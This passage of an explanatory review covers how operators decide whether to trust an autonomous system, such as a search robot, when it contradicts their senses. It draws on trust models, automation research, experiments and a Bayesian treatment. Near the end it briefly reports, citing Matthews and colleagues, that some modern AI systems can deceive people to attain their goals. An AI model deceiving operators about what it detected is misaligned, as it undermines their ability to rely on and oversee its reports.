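# Operator trust when an autonomous system contradicts what a person perceives

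## What does the model of ability, benevolence and integrity say about trust?

Operator trust is a person's willingness to depend on a machine when something they care about is at stake. The operator is anyone who supervises the machine, works with it or acts on its output. Some of these machines are autonomous systems, which make their own judgements or choose their own actions within a task rather than only carrying out fixed commands. A perceptual conflict occurs when such a system's judgement contradicts what the operator sees, hears or feels, and the operator can act on only one of the two.

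Much of the research on this choice takes its vocabulary from management studies. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) traced an employee's trust in a colleague to three beliefs: that the colleague can do the job (ability), wishes the employee well (benevolence) and keeps to principles the employee finds acceptable (integrity). Researchers have since applied the model in other fields, including online shopping and automation, as *I Think You Are Trustworthy, Need I Say More?* notes.

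### A search robot and a building that looks safe

Suppose a search robot enters an office building ahead of a small team, and its sensor reports a threat in a ground-floor room. The operator looks through the doorway, sees desks, chairs and an open window, and hears and smells nothing. The sensor may have detected something that human senses miss, such as an odourless gas or a person lying behind a cabinet, or it may have misread a warm radiator. The operator has to keep the team out or send it in, and the threat may or may not be real, so there are four possible outcomes.

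| | The operator follows the robot | The operator follows their own eyes |
|---|---|---|
| The threat is real | The team stays out and avoids harm | The team walks into danger (under-reliance) |
| The building is safe | The team loses time, and anyone inside who needs help waits longer (over-reliance) | The team goes in and gets on with the search |

Reliance means acting on the machine's output. Over-reliance is acting on output that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting output that is right. The two errors are rarely equally harmful. Here, acting on a false alarm wastes minutes, but dismissing a correct warning may lead to a death. If the robot instead wrongly reported an all-clear while the operator saw something suspicious, over-reliance would be the error that could kill someone.

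Calibrated trust is trust that matches what the machine can do in the situation. It doesn't guarantee a good result in every case. An operator who follows the sensor because they correctly believe it is usually right about hidden people will still sometimes keep a team waiting outside an empty building. We can therefore learn little from one false alarm about whether the operator's trust was well placed. To judge that, we need a series of cases or good knowledge of the sensor, along with a calculation of whether the sensor or the operator is probably right.

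### The definition, clause by clause

Mayer and colleagues define trust as the willingness of one party, the trustor, "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party", the trustee. This willingness is based on the trustor's expectation that the trustee will do a particular thing that matters to the trustor, and it holds whether or not the trustor can monitor or control the trustee.

The model defines trust as a willingness, so trust is a state of mind that comes before any action. A trustor takes a risk only by acting on it. For example, an operator can trust a robot while it sits unused in its charging dock. Operators can also rely on a system they don't trust, so a researcher who records only whether they obeyed an alarm has measured reliance rather than trust.

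"Vulnerable" means the trustor could lose something important. An operator who has a spare afternoon and a second robot on the way would lose very little if the first robot's report were wrong, and so hardly needs to trust it.

The "other party" must be identifiable, and the trustor must perceive it as acting by its own choice. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a farmer who plants a crop and hopes for rain. The farmer takes a risk but doesn't trust the weather, because there is nobody to be vulnerable to. The farmer doesn't trust the weather forecasters in this sense either, because they supply data about the rain but don't control it. Believing that they are accurate changes how risky the planting seems. A robot that reports a threat is somewhat like a forecaster, which is one reason to question whether the model fits machines at all.

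The phrase "particular action" ties trust to a task. In the 1995 article, the question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete without "to do what?" Our operator may trust the robot to climb stairs but not to tell an occupied room from an empty one.

The last clause, about monitoring and control, doesn't fit a perceptual conflict well. Mayer and colleagues have in mind a trustor who can't monitor the trustee, or who would be willing to be vulnerable even if they couldn't. They treat monitoring as a sign that the trustor is reluctant to take a risk. But an operator who looks through the doorway has already monitored the robot, if imperfectly, and what they saw contradicts it. Following the alarm now takes more than trusting an unchecked machine, because the operator must also decide that their own check was less reliable than the robot.

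Definitions of trust are plentiful. Barends, Wietrak and Rousseau (2024), in *Intra-organisational trust*, cite a systematic review that counted more than 15 in management research alone. They find the same core in the two definitions that became standard, the 1995 one and another from 1998: an intention to accept vulnerability, and positive expectations about the other party. (Rousseau helped write the second of these, so this is partly a scholar reading her own work.)

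### Confidence, cooperation and predictability

Mayer and colleagues distinguish trust from three related ideas that are often confused with it. One is confidence, which they separate from trust using a distinction from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. A person who leaves home every morning without a weapon, never considering the alternative, is confident, whereas a person who weighs the options and picks one despite the chance of disappointment is trusting. An operator who has never imagined the sensor failing is confident in this sense. That confidence ends when the sensor's report conflicts with what the operator sees, because a room that looks empty makes the operator consider that the sensor could be wrong.

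People can cooperate without trust when something else removes the risk. In the 1995 example, an employee works smoothly with a colleague they distrust because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any harm. Standing orders can have the same effect with a robot. If the rules require every team to withdraw on every alarm, the operator will withdraw, and an observer can't tell from this whether the operator trusts the sensor.

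Someone can be predictable without being trusted. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a boss who always "shoots the messenger". Everyone knows how this boss will react to bad news, so nobody brings any. A robot that raised an alarm in every room with a radiator would also be predictable, but an operator who had noticed the pattern would not rely on its alarms.

### The three beliefs

Ability, benevolence and integrity make up perceived trustworthiness, which is a belief about the trustee. Trust is the willingness that follows from that belief. Mayer and colleagues chose these three factors after reviewing earlier theories, some with a single factor and one with ten, and argued that the three would account for most of perceived trustworthiness. They note in a footnote that Aristotle's *Rhetoric* has a similar trio: a speaker's intelligence, character and goodwill towards the audience.

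Ability is the set of skills and characteristics that let a party have influence within a specific domain. A manager may trust a gifted analyst with figures but keep them away from an important customer because they have no talent for dealing with people. Similarly, an operator judging a sensor's ability has to consider whether it can detect a particular kind of threat in a particular kind of room, and a good record outdoors is weaker evidence of that than it seems.

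Benevolence is the extent to which the trustor believes that the trustee wants to do them good, apart from any selfish profit motive. An example is a mentor who helps a protégé without obligation or reward. The operator might believe that the robot's designers set the alarm to protect the team, or that they made it oversensitive so that nobody could blame the manufacturer for a missed threat.

Integrity is the trustor's belief that the trustee keeps to principles the trustor can accept. Someone who pursues profit at all costs keeps to a principle, but most trustors would reject it, so they would not credit that person with integrity. People judge integrity from past consistency, others' reports, signs of a sense of justice, and whether actions match words. The operator might ask whether the robot applies the same alarm threshold in every room, and whether its display shows when a signal is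 weak.

Mayer and colleagues claim that these beliefs are separable, though not necessarily unrelated. They use the would-be mentor to show how weakness in any one of the three can undermine trust. An honest mentor may know too little about the company to be useful. A brilliant and honest mentor may feel no attachment to the protégé, who would then be wise to keep quiet about mistakes. A kind but inept mentor can do real damage by telling the wrong person the wrong thing.

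It doesn't always do so, though. Mayer and colleagues also imagine a capable manager who treats other people badly but is very loyal to one employee. That employee may trust the manager, or may wonder when the manager will treat them badly too. The 1995 article doesn't settle this case, or how low one belief can fall before trust is lost. Mayer and Davis (1999) wrote in *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management* that the way the beliefs combine varies with the person and the situation. This is plausible, but it makes the model hard to refute, because almost any set of weights would be compatible with it. The model identifies the beliefs that contribute to trust but doesn't specify how much each one counts.

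In the model, the basis of trust changes over time. Before the trustor knows anything about the trustee, trust depends on the trustor's disposition. Early in the relationship, integrity should matter most, because the trustor can learn about it from third parties and from watching how the trustee treats others. Benevolence towards the trustor shows only through direct dealings, so its influence should grow as the two interact. An operator on a first shift with the robot can rely on the manual and colleagues' stories, but would only later form beliefs about whose interests the machine serves.

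The 1995 article makes no matching prediction for ability. Fletcher, Summers and colleagues (2024), in *Initial development of perceptions of ability and intent factors of (un)trustworthiness*, followed people in short-term teams and found that their views of teammates' abilities tended to change quickly and nonlinearly, while their views of teammates' intentions changed at a steady rate. Signs of poor team performance lowered perceived trustworthiness and raised perceived untrustworthiness, whereas signs of good performance raised perceived trustworthiness but did not lower perceived untrustworthiness. The study treats intent as a whole, so it can't show whether integrity comes before benevolence.

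### From belief to action and back again

Trust depends on beliefs about the trustee and on the trustor's propensity to trust, a stable, general willingness to trust people that is shaped by upbringing, personality and culture. Propensity ranges from blind trust to a refusal to trust whatever the evidence. It matters most before the trustor has any information about the trustee, but Mayer and colleagues think that it can also strengthen the effect of the three beliefs afterwards. Two operators with the same training and the same opinion of the sensor might therefore differ in how far they would rely on it.

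Perceived risk has a narrower meaning in the model than in ordinary speech. It covers the trustor's beliefs about likely gains and losses apart from anything to do with this trustee. Mayer and colleagues propose that the trustor takes the risk if trust exceeds the perceived risk, and otherwise holds back. They call the resulting act "risk taking in relationship", and their standard example is a supervisor who hands an important account to an employee. For the operator, the corresponding act is relying on the robot.

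To apply the threshold to a warning, we first have to ask which choice exposes the operator to the robot's mistakes. If nobody inside needs rescuing, staying out risks only a wasted half-hour, and an operator with a rather low opinion of the sensor might still heed the warning. If a colleague lies injured upstairs, staying out is a much greater risk, and the same opinion of the sensor may no longer be enough. The operator's reliance can therefore change while their trust stays the same. With a false all-clear, the operator is exposed to the robot's mistake by entering, which requires a great deal of trust.

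In the last step, a feedback loop, the trustor sees how the risk turned out and revises the three beliefs, which then determine trust the next time. Mayer and colleagues specify that the outcome affects trust through these beliefs, whereas earlier theorists had it affect trust directly. The difference matters because the same outcome can change different beliefs. Suppose the team withdraws, and specialists then sweep the building and find nothing. The operator may conclude that the sensor is poor (ability), that the robot's makers care more about their own liability than about the team's time (benevolence), or that the robot breaks the alarm rule in its manual (integrity). In the 1995 article, Mayer and colleagues say only that the attribution depends on the situation.

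The loop also requires the trustor to see the outcome. An operator who heeds the alarm, drives away and never hears what was in the room has learned nothing about the sensor. But beliefs can also change without any risk taking. Mayer and Davis give the example of a trustee who visibly improves as they learn, which raises the trustor's view of their ability even though the trustor has risked nothing on them.

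Context affects trust at every stage. When a middle manager reverses an earlier decision, employees may doubt the manager's integrity until they learn that the order came from above. Mayer and colleagues conclude that strong organisational controls can stop trust from growing, because good conduct then looks like obedience and others can tell little about the person from it.

Schoorman, Mayer and Davis returned to this point in 2007, in a second article on the model in the *Academy of Management Review*. They kept the three factors and restated trust as the amount of risk a person is willing to take with another party. They argued that when the risk is greater than this, a control system can lower it to a level the person will accept, though too much control still gives the trustee no chance to show how they would act without it. For example, if a second sensor had to confirm every alarm,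 the operator could rely on the robot while trusting it less. They also extended the model from pairs of people to groups and organisations, stressed that one party can trust another without being trusted in return, and allowed for emotion, which the original had mostly left out.

### Evidence from workplaces

*Trust, Trustworthiness, and Trust Propensity* (Colquitt, Scott and LePine, 2007) is the main test of whether the three beliefs contribute separately to trust or are one general good impression. It is a meta-analysis that statistically pools 132 independent samples of adults in work settings. After correction for measurement error, trust correlated at 0.67 with perceived ability, 0.63 with benevolence, 0.62 with integrity and only 0.27 with propensity to trust, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

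Those figures are similar for all three beliefs. People who think well of a colleague in one respect tend to do so in the others, and the correlations between the beliefs ranged from 0.62 to 0.68. Colquitt and colleagues therefore estimated what each belief adds when the others are held constant.

| | Correlation with trust | Separate contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | 0.67 | 0.39 |
| Benevolence | 0.63 | 0.26 |
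| Integrity | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Propensity to trust | 0.27 | 0.12 |

All four contributions were statistically significant. The drop for integrity, from 0.62 to 0.15, shows how much it overlaps with the other three factors. Multiplying each of the other contributions by that factor's correlation with integrity splits the original 0.62 into its parts. About 0.26 comes through ability, 0.18 through benevolence and 0.03 through propensity, which leaves 0.15 for integrity itself. By the same arithmetic, the four factors jointly account for about 55 per cent of the variation in trust. That is a lot for a psychological model, though some of it may come from people filling in every questionnaire in the same mood. Colquitt and colleagues warn that ratings from a single source may have inflated many of the correlations.

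Trust in turn correlated at 0.42 with risk taking. This is the workplace result closest to the operator's decision, because risk taking included deferring to the other party, forgoing monitoring and rejecting safeguards. The correlation corresponds to roughly 18 per cent of the variation in behaviour, so most of what people did depended on other things. In the 1995 diagram, the beliefs affect action only through trust. Colquitt and colleagues found that ability and integrity still predicted risk taking after accounting for trust, so people sometimes act directly on a judgement that the other party is competent.

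The finding that each of the three beliefs helps predict trust is more solid than their ranking. Integrity correlated at 0.67 with trust in leaders but at only 0.13 with trust in co-workers, though the second figure comes from only four samples. Ability seemed to matter more, and integrity less, in manufacturing jobs than in management, but this comparison also rests on a handful of studies. The weights of 0.39, 0.26 and 0.15 therefore can't be assumed to hold for a search robot.

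Most of the underlying studies also measured beliefs and trust at a single point in time, so they can't show that a belief caused the trust. Barends and colleagues grade the meta-analysis at level C for this reason, on a scale that runs from AA down to D. The statistical model adds up the separate contributions of each belief, so it doesn't test the stronger claim by Mayer and colleagues that a lack of any one belief can undermine trust however good the others are.

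Mayer and Davis conducted one of the few studies that measured changes in trust, at a small plastics factory in the American Midwest. They surveyed its production staff three times over 14 months, during which management replaced an appraisal system that the workers considered inaccurate. Each worker's appraisal fell on the anniversary of their hiring, so it was more or less random who had gone through the new system by the last survey. Among the 79 workers with usable answers before and after, trust in top management rose by 0.36 points on a five-point scale for those whose supervisors had appraised them under the new system, and by 0.03 for the rest.

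This result fits the model, but the study did not clearly show that the three beliefs carried the effect. Beliefs about ability, benevolence and integrity all moved in the predicted direction, though none of the effects reached statistical significance, perhaps because there were so few workers. A separate analysis of the final survey, with 185 people, did find that opinions of the appraisal system were linked to trust through the three beliefs. Integrity had the largest weight and ability the smallest. This reverses the order in the meta-analysis, but is consistent with the claim that the weights depend on the situation. The workers' answers also fit a model with distinct factors better than one with a single overall impression, although correlations between the three beliefs in that survey ranged from 0.73 to 0.78.

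Because the factors overlap that much, researchers still dispute how many there are. *I Think You Are Trustworthy, Need I Say More?* describes the research on this question as ongoing and at times contested, and points to a rival model with two kinds of trust, one based on reasoning and the other on feeling.

Hancock, Kessler and colleagues (2023), in *How and why humans trust*, pooled 338 studies of trust between people and argued that the 1995 model is too narrow, mainly because it neglects the setting in which the two parties meet. In the experiments they reviewed, the best predictors of perceived trustworthiness were the trustee's reputation and the closeness between the two parties. Their criticism is a little unfair to the 1995 text, which has a whole section on context and treats what third parties say about the trustee as evidence of integrity. It applies better to the diagram that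 most later researchers took from the text, which reduces context to a single box for perceived risk. Mayer and colleagues had also limited the model to a specific trustor and a specific trustee within an organisation, and warned that its propositions might not hold for relationships in other settings.

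## Does a model of trust between people hold for machines?

The 1995 definition of trust requires the trustor to perceive the trustee as acting with volition, or by its own will. Most machines seem to fail this condition. A smoke detector, like the farmer's rain, has no will. It sounds whenever enough particles enter its chamber.

The condition is about perception, though, so the trustee doesn't need to actually have a will. An operator who thinks the search robot is trying to protect the team meets the condition, even if they are wrong about the robot, but one who thinks of it as a mobile sensor doesn't. Taken literally, the 1995 definition applies only to the first operator, although both are deciding whether to enter the same room.

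Ability is easy to apply to machines, since a machine can be good at its job without wanting anything. Benevolence and integrity are harder to apply. Benevolence means wanting someone's good. Integrity means keeping to one's principles, and it would be odd to credit a machine with that if it could not depart from them. Some researchers have replaced beliefs about benevolence and integrity with others that suit machines better. Others apply them to the people behind the machine, or accept that operators will treat some machines as if they had intentions.

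### Performance, process and purpose

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, provides a widely used set of replacements. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine, and the definition does not mention will. Mayer and colleagues had defined trust as a willingness. Lee and See called it an attitude to distinguish it from the intention to rely on something, because workload or self-confidence can change that intention while trust stays the same.

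They then sorted the reasons for trusting automation into three groups and matched each to a belief in the 1995 model.

| Basis of trust | What the operator considers | Matching belief | Example for the search robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | What the machine does and how reliably | Ability | It found the hidden person in most past searches |
| Process | How the machine works and whether its algorithms suit the situation | Integrity | It raises an alarm only when two readings agree |
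| Purpose | Why the designers built it and whether this use fits their intent | Benevolence | Its makers designed it to protect teams indoors |

Operators can infer one basis of trust from another. They can infer a sound mechanism from a good record, and something of what the designers wanted from the mechanism. Lee and See expect trust to suffer when these inferences clash, as they would if the manual said that an alarm required two agreeing readings and the robot raised one over a warm radiator alone. They also expect trust with several bases to be sturdier than trust with one. In a perceptual conflict, an operator who knew only the robot's record would have no explanation for an alarm in an empty-looking room, whereas one who knew that the sensor detects odourless gas would understand how the room could look safe and still be dangerous.

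The match with the 1995 beliefs is looser than the table suggests. A landmine that explodes under a soldier's boot is working as its designers intended, but nobody would call it benevolent towards the soldier. A robot's algorithm might suit the task perfectly while its display hides weak signals from the operator, which most people would regard as a failure of integrity. The line between performance and process is also inconsistent. Lee and See list predictability under performance in their text, but put one theorist's "predictability" under process when classifying earlier theories.

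Khan and Buck (2019), in *Role of Effective Communication in Trust Building*, report a test of part of this scheme by Theodore Jensen and others on their project. The team recruited 163 people online who had no experience with drones and asked them to imagine operating one in a safety-critical task. Each person watched one of four videos. One gave a basic description, and the others added information about the drone's performance, its process or both. People who received performance information tended to rate the drone's ability higher. Those who received process information tended to rate both its integrity and its ability higher, as we'd expect if people infer how well a machine works from how it works. The videos didn't vary the drone's purpose, so the study didn't test the link between purpose and benevolence. The ratings were also first impressions, since nobody had used the drone.

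### The people behind the machine

In the same study, participants who felt that rules and safeguards backed the system, which researchers call structural assurance, held all three beliefs more strongly. The drone belonged to a law enforcement agency, and people seem to have judged it partly by that institutional backing. Lee and See describe something similar in trust between people, where we trust an engineer we have never met because engineers are trained and regulated.

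Lee and See write that automation "lacks intentionality" but embodies the intentions of its designers, which suggests a way to meet the volition condition. On this view, asking whether the robot is benevolent is shorthand for asking about people who have wills, such as the manufacturer's engineers or the fire service managers who chose it. An operator can judge their motives without supposing that the robot wants anything.

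But operators may not think of the machine and its makers as one party. Khan and Buck describe an experiment in which 147 people classified images over five rounds with an automated target detector. In each round they chose how many images to hand over to the system, and their pay depended on the joint result. After every round the system displayed a message admitting its errors and attributing them to itself ("I"), its developers or a third-party algorithm, depending on the participant. The system's reliability affected both how much work people handed over and how much they said they trusted it. Who was blamed affected only what they said, and they took a more favourable view of the system when the message blamed the system itself than when it blamed the developers.

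Khan and Buck conclude that people treat an automated system as a distinct social actor and not merely as a reflection of its developers. They may be right, but people dislike blame-shifting from anyone, so a participant who saw the system and its developers as a single party could also have disliked the developer message for sounding like an excuse. The experiment is better evidence that a machine's wording affects people's opinion of it than that people believe it has a will of its own.

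*Automation Biases in Human-Robot Trust Interactions* (Alarcon, 2021) reviews research from the Air Force Research Laboratory and elsewhere on two rival accounts of how people respond to machines. According to the "computers as social actors" account, people apply social rules to machines without thinking. They are polite to desktop computers and return favours to them, but afterwards tell the experimenter that computers have no feelings. The "unique-agent hypothesis" predicts that people will judge machines by separate standards, expecting near-perfect performance and so reacting more strongly when a machine errs than when a person does.

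Alarcon finds support for both. In one experiment, people trusted a computer's advice about number sequences more than the same advice from an avatar or a human, but their trust in the computer fell faster once its advice became less reliable. Other studies found that people hold robots less morally accountable than humans and considered Aibo, a robotic dog, less responsible for its actions than a real dog. Politeness to a machine is therefore weak evidence that the person perceives volition in it, since someone can thank a cash machine out of habit.

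### Tool or teammate

Whether operators see a will in the machine might explain how they trust it. Matthews, Cumings and colleagues (2026) base a theory on this possibility in *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?*. They propose that an operator understands a machine through a mental model, a simplified picture that helps to explain what the machine is doing and predict what it will do next. The operator may picture the machine either as an advanced tool or as a humanlike teammate with beliefs and intentions.

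A humanlike body, a voice and signs of social skill make the teammate model more likely, whereas numerical displays favour the tool model. People also differ in how readily they see human qualities in things. The same operator can switch from one model to the other, for example when a chatty assistant makes a clumsy remark and stops seeming human.

The theory predicts different kinds of trust and disagreement for each model, depending on whether the operator's attitude to the machine is favourable.

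| How the operator sees the machine | Attitude | Expected trust | Expected conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Positive | High, from performance | Low |
| Tool | Negative | Low, from performance | Disagreement about analysis |
| Teammate | Positive | High, from the relationship | Low |
| Teammate | Negative | Low, from the relationship | Personal disagreement |

These are tendencies. Someone who sees the robot as a teammate still cares about its performance, since a friendly robot that misses every threat would be useless to them.

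Suppose two operators hear an alarm from the room that looks empty. The one who sees the robot as a tool asks what the sensor measures and how much weight a heat reading deserves against a clear view of the furniture. This operator can compromise by adjusting the weights. They also expect a tool to work almost without error, so a few false alarms may greatly reduce their trust, but they don't need it to be polite. The operator who sees a teammate is more likely to explain the alarm with a story about the robot's motives. Perhaps it is being overcautious, or is trying to take over the operator's job. The operator can't compromise between two incompatible stories and has to accept that one fits the evidence better. Matthews and colleagues expect this operator to need some confidence in the robot's good faith as well as in its sensors.

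They also expect the two operators to explain errors differently. If the alarm proves false, the first operator would likely blame poor design or the use of the robot in a setting it wasn't intended for. The second may suspect the robot of being unhelpful or even hostile.

The theory is attractive because it lets researchers measure the volition condition. Benevolence and integrity should matter more to operators the more they see a mind in the machine. But the theory fits awkwardly with the idea that intentions belong to designers. Matthews and colleagues base trust in a tool on performance alone and treat suspicion of an organisation's motives as part of relationship trust. This leaves no obvious place for an operator who sees the robot as only a tool but thinks its manufacturer is dishonest.

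Matthews and colleagues call the theory preliminary, and the evidence for the teammate model is thin. Some of it comes from a questionnaire describing 20 security scenarios. In ten, a robot assesses a threat from physical measurements such as chemical traces, and in the other ten it assesses psychological signs such as an aggressive posture. A factor analysis, which looks for groups of answers that rise and fall together, found two distinct but correlated kinds of trust. The researchers take these to reflect the tool and teammate models. A simpler explanation is that people think robots are better at detecting chemicals than at reading body language. The 1995 model already allows for this, because it treats ability as specific to a task.

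In one of the group's threat-judgement experiments, people also trusted a robot less when it talked through its reasoning, which its designers had expected to increase trust. Matthews and colleagues suggest that the talk made the robot seem like an obstructive teammate, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result. They acknowledge that cause and effect in their theory might be reversed, that people have limited awareness of their own mental models, and that no standard questionnaire yet separates trust in performance from trust in a relationship.

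### Rewriting the questionnaire

Researchers commonly measure beliefs about machines by adapting the questionnaire that Mayer and Davis used for managers. Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023) reproduce their version for a simulated reconnaissance robot in *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words*. In two online experiments, the robot entered a series of buildings ahead of the participant, checked each one with a camera, a microphone and a sensor for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and recommended whether to put on protective gear. In the simulation, a participant who entered a dangerous building without the gear always died.

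Ability was easy to adapt and grew from six statements to 13, including separate ones about each sensor. Benevolence still had five statements, but the researchers had to replace one about going "out of its way to help me" with "The robot understands my goals in the mission", because the robot's helpfulness was fixed in advance. They cut the integrity statements from six to three, which covered consistency, values and sound principles. Two of the discarded statements concerned justice and fairness, which had no bearing on the task, and the third implied that the robot would share its plans.

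These choices are sensible, but a good score for a machine doesn't mean quite the same thing as a good score for a manager. Going out of one's way to help is close to what Mayer and colleagues meant by benevolence, which they illustrated with a mentor who helps without being obliged to. Understanding someone's goals is closer to ability, since a confidence trickster can understand a victim's goals very well without wishing them well. Without fairness, integrity resembles Lee and See's process.

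Gurney and colleagues also found that people who made more correct choices rated the robot as more benevolent, even after the researchers allowed for the version of the robot and how often each person had complied. The robot's advice was scripted and the same for everyone working with the same version, so any difference in their results came from their own decisions to accept or ignore it, not from the robot. Each additional correct choice went with a rise of about 0.13 points in the benevolence rating, on a seven-point scale, in the first experiment, which had 24 choices, and 0.10 in the second, which had 45. The same pattern appeared for integrity only in the first experiment, and the evidence for ability was weak.

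One possible reason is that people who had done well felt good and gave the robot some of the credit. The data are correlational, so they can't settle this. Gurney and colleagues also raise a more basic worry, that asking whether a robot is concerned about someone's welfare may prompt people to think of it as humanlike. A participant can answer a question about the robot's benevolence without having thought about it before being asked.

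### Does integrity have an effect of its own?

People's beliefs about a colleague's ability, benevolence and integrity overlap heavily, and their beliefs about a machine could overlap even more. Fischer, Kim and Hong (2023), in *The Effect of Trust and its Antecedents on Robot Acceptance*, surveyed 239 people online about Pepper, a humanoid social robot. Participants saw a picture and read a description, then rated the warmth and competence of social robots. They also rated Pepper's ability, benevolence and integrity, how far they would trust it, and whether they intended to use it.

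Fischer and colleagues used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the link between two things passes through a third. They multiplied the strength of the link from warmth to each belief by the strength of the link from that belief to trust. The products were 0.16 for ability, 0.13 for benevolence and 0.10 for integrity, and only the one for integrity was not statistically significant. They then tried a model in which integrity influenced trust through the other two beliefs, and both routes were significant. They concluded that integrity predicts trust only through ability and benevolence, as an earlier study of robots in high-risk settings had also suggested.

 

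The integrity path narrowly missed statistical significance because its 95 per cent confidence interval, -0.002 to 0.218, included zero. The data hardly distinguish its estimate of 0.10 from the significant estimate of 0.13. Participants also answered everything in one sitting, so Fischer and colleagues assumed the order of the beliefs in their model rather than observing it. In their final model, which added the intention to use the robot, integrity had its own significant path through trust, so "only through ability and benevolence" is too strong. Integrity also made the smallest separate contribution of the three beliefs in the workplace studies that Colquitt and colleagues pooled, so its weakness here may have little to do with robots.

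Benevolence can have its own effect on trust when the machine has power over people. Matthews and colleagues describe a study of delivery drivers that used a modified Mayer and Davis questionnaire. The drivers considered AI managers less benevolent than human ones, and this predicted lower trust even after the analysis controlled for ability and integrity.

### The same offence by a human and a robot

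A more direct test is to have a person and a robot let someone down in the same way. Alarcon reports four studies that used a game called Checkmate, and three of them made this comparison. The participant, as banker, lends real money to a runner, who collects boxes in a virtual maze and then sends money back. The runner is supposedly a person or a robot, but its actions are prerecorded. It behaves well for two rounds, lets the banker down in the third and fourth, and behaves well again in the fifth.

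In the full version of the game, the runner can break trust in three ways. It breaks trust in its ability by running into buildings and missing boxes. It breaks trust in its benevolence by collecting red boxes, whose proceeds it can't share. It breaks trust in its integrity by collecting plenty of boxes but sending back less than it promised. The banker gets back half the loan in every case, so only the apparent reason for the shortfall differs.

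*Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions*, a 2022 conference paper by Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues, adds results from 44 people who played in person.

| Experiment | Violations | Perceived trustworthiness | Money risked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | Broken promise only | No significant human-robot difference | No significant difference |
| Study 2, online | All three | Human partners only | Human partners only |
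| Study 3, in person | All three | Robot lost more for ability and benevolence, with no difference for integrity | No difference |
| Study 4, online | All three | Human lost more overall, with no difference for integrity | Not reported |
| 2022 paper, in person | All three | No significant difference | More risked with the robot after a violation |

Alarcon writes in summary that robots lost more trustworthiness than humans did, which matches Study 3, but leaves out the opposite result in Study 4. The two studies had different settings, and one compared average ratings while the other compared rates of change. Alarcon gives no sample sizes or test statistics for the individual studies, so it is hard to say which deserves more weight. A later passage attributes some human-robot differences to Study 1, but the same sentence appears in the 2022 paper as a description of that paper's own results,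 which is probably where it belongs.

The 2022 experiment had only about seven people for each combination of partner and violation, and Alarcon and colleagues warn that it was underpowered. The procedures match those of Study 3 and the researchers were still collecting data, so the participants may be an early part of the Study 3 sample. If so, the tendency to risk more money with the robot disappeared as the sample grew.

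The kind of violation had a clearer effect than the kind of partner. In Study 2, poor ability lowered every rating the most, and participants reacted similarly to selfishness and broken promises. In the 2022 experiment, ratings of benevolence and integrity fell by similar amounts whichever violation occurred. Participants saw even a runner that only bumped into buildings as less kind and less honest. People may not separate the three beliefs very much after a bad result, whether the partner is a human or a robot.

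The game also has a weakness related to the volition condition. Keeping money is selfish only if the runner has some use for it, and Alarcon and colleagues concede that a profit-taking robot may have confused people. The comparison was also uneven because the robot sat near the participant, moving and making sounds, while the human partner was in another room.

### Which parts carry over

Ability is the part of the model that needs the least change to apply to machines. Operators can judge it from a machine's record, and information about performance raises their estimate of it, while visible incompetence lowers that estimate. Beliefs also seem to lead to trust, and trust to action, as they do between people. Outcomes seem to feed back into beliefs too, though the feedback is less discriminating than the 1995 article implies.

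The social exchange between trustor and trustee transfers less well to machines. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people running a simulated pasteurisation plant could hand over control of a pump to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator. The same controller ran the pump in both cases. People's willingness to delegate to the supposed operator depended partly on how trustworthy they thought they appeared, but their willingness to delegate to the machine did not. An operator may worry about a colleague's opinion of them when overruling that colleague, but has less reason to worry about this when overruling a robot.

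The timing of trust can differ too. Mayer and colleagues expected beliefs about benevolence to grow slowly as people dealt with each other. Lee and See cite work in which operators who had read a description of an automated system's purpose had strong faith in it from the start.

Benevolence and integrity apply to some machines more than others. For a gas alarm with a fixed threshold, performance and process cover most of what an operator needs to know, and any question about motives is about the manufacturer or the employer. A robot that chooses which rooms to search and explains itself in the first person is more likely to seem to have a will, and the 1995 terms then describe how the operator sees the robot, whether or not they describe the robot itself. Matthews and colleagues add that some modern AI systems can deceive people to attain their goals. With such a system, an operator facing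 an alarm in a room that looks empty has to consider both whether the sensor works and whether the report matches what the system detected.

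## When should an operator believe the machine over their own senses?

Even if the search robot accurately reports what its sensor detects, the operator has to decide how much weight to give that report when the room looks empty. Probability theory gives an answer if we know how often the robot and the operator are each right, how common threats are, and how bad each kind of mistake would be. Few people could do this calculation while standing in a doorway, but we can use the result to judge whether it was reasonable to follow the robot or overrule it.

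### Combining two reports

An observer's hit rate is the share of real threats that they report. Their false-alarm rate is the share of safe rooms in which they report a threat. Both matter, because an observer who reports a threat in every room has a perfect hit rate, but their reports don't help distinguish dangerous rooms from safe ones. The base rate is the share of all rooms that contain a threat.

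Suppose the operator has a hit rate of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent, and the robot has rates of 90 and 10 per cent. The likelihood ratio of a report is its probability when there is a threat divided by its probability when the room is safe. A ratio above 1 makes a threat more probable, a ratio below 1 makes it less probable, and a ratio of 1 leaves the probability unchanged. The robot's alarm has a ratio of 90/10, or 9. The operator sees nothing in 20 per cent of dangerous rooms and 80 per cent of safe ones, so "I see nothing" has a ratio of 20/80, or 1/4.

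By Bayes' rule, the probability of a threat given both reports is the base rate, times the probability of getting those two reports in a dangerous room, divided by the overall probability of getting them. The probability that the room is safe has the same divisor. If we divide one by the other, the divisor cancels and leaves the odds:

odds after the reports = odds before × (probability of both reports if there is a threat ÷ probability of both reports if the room is safe)

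Now assume that the two observers' errors are independent. Among dangerous rooms, the robot is no more likely to miss the threats that the operator misses, and among safe rooms, the two don't tend to raise false alarms together. The probability of both reports is then the product of the separate probabilities, and the rule becomes:

odds after = odds before × robot's likelihood ratio × operator's likelihood ratio

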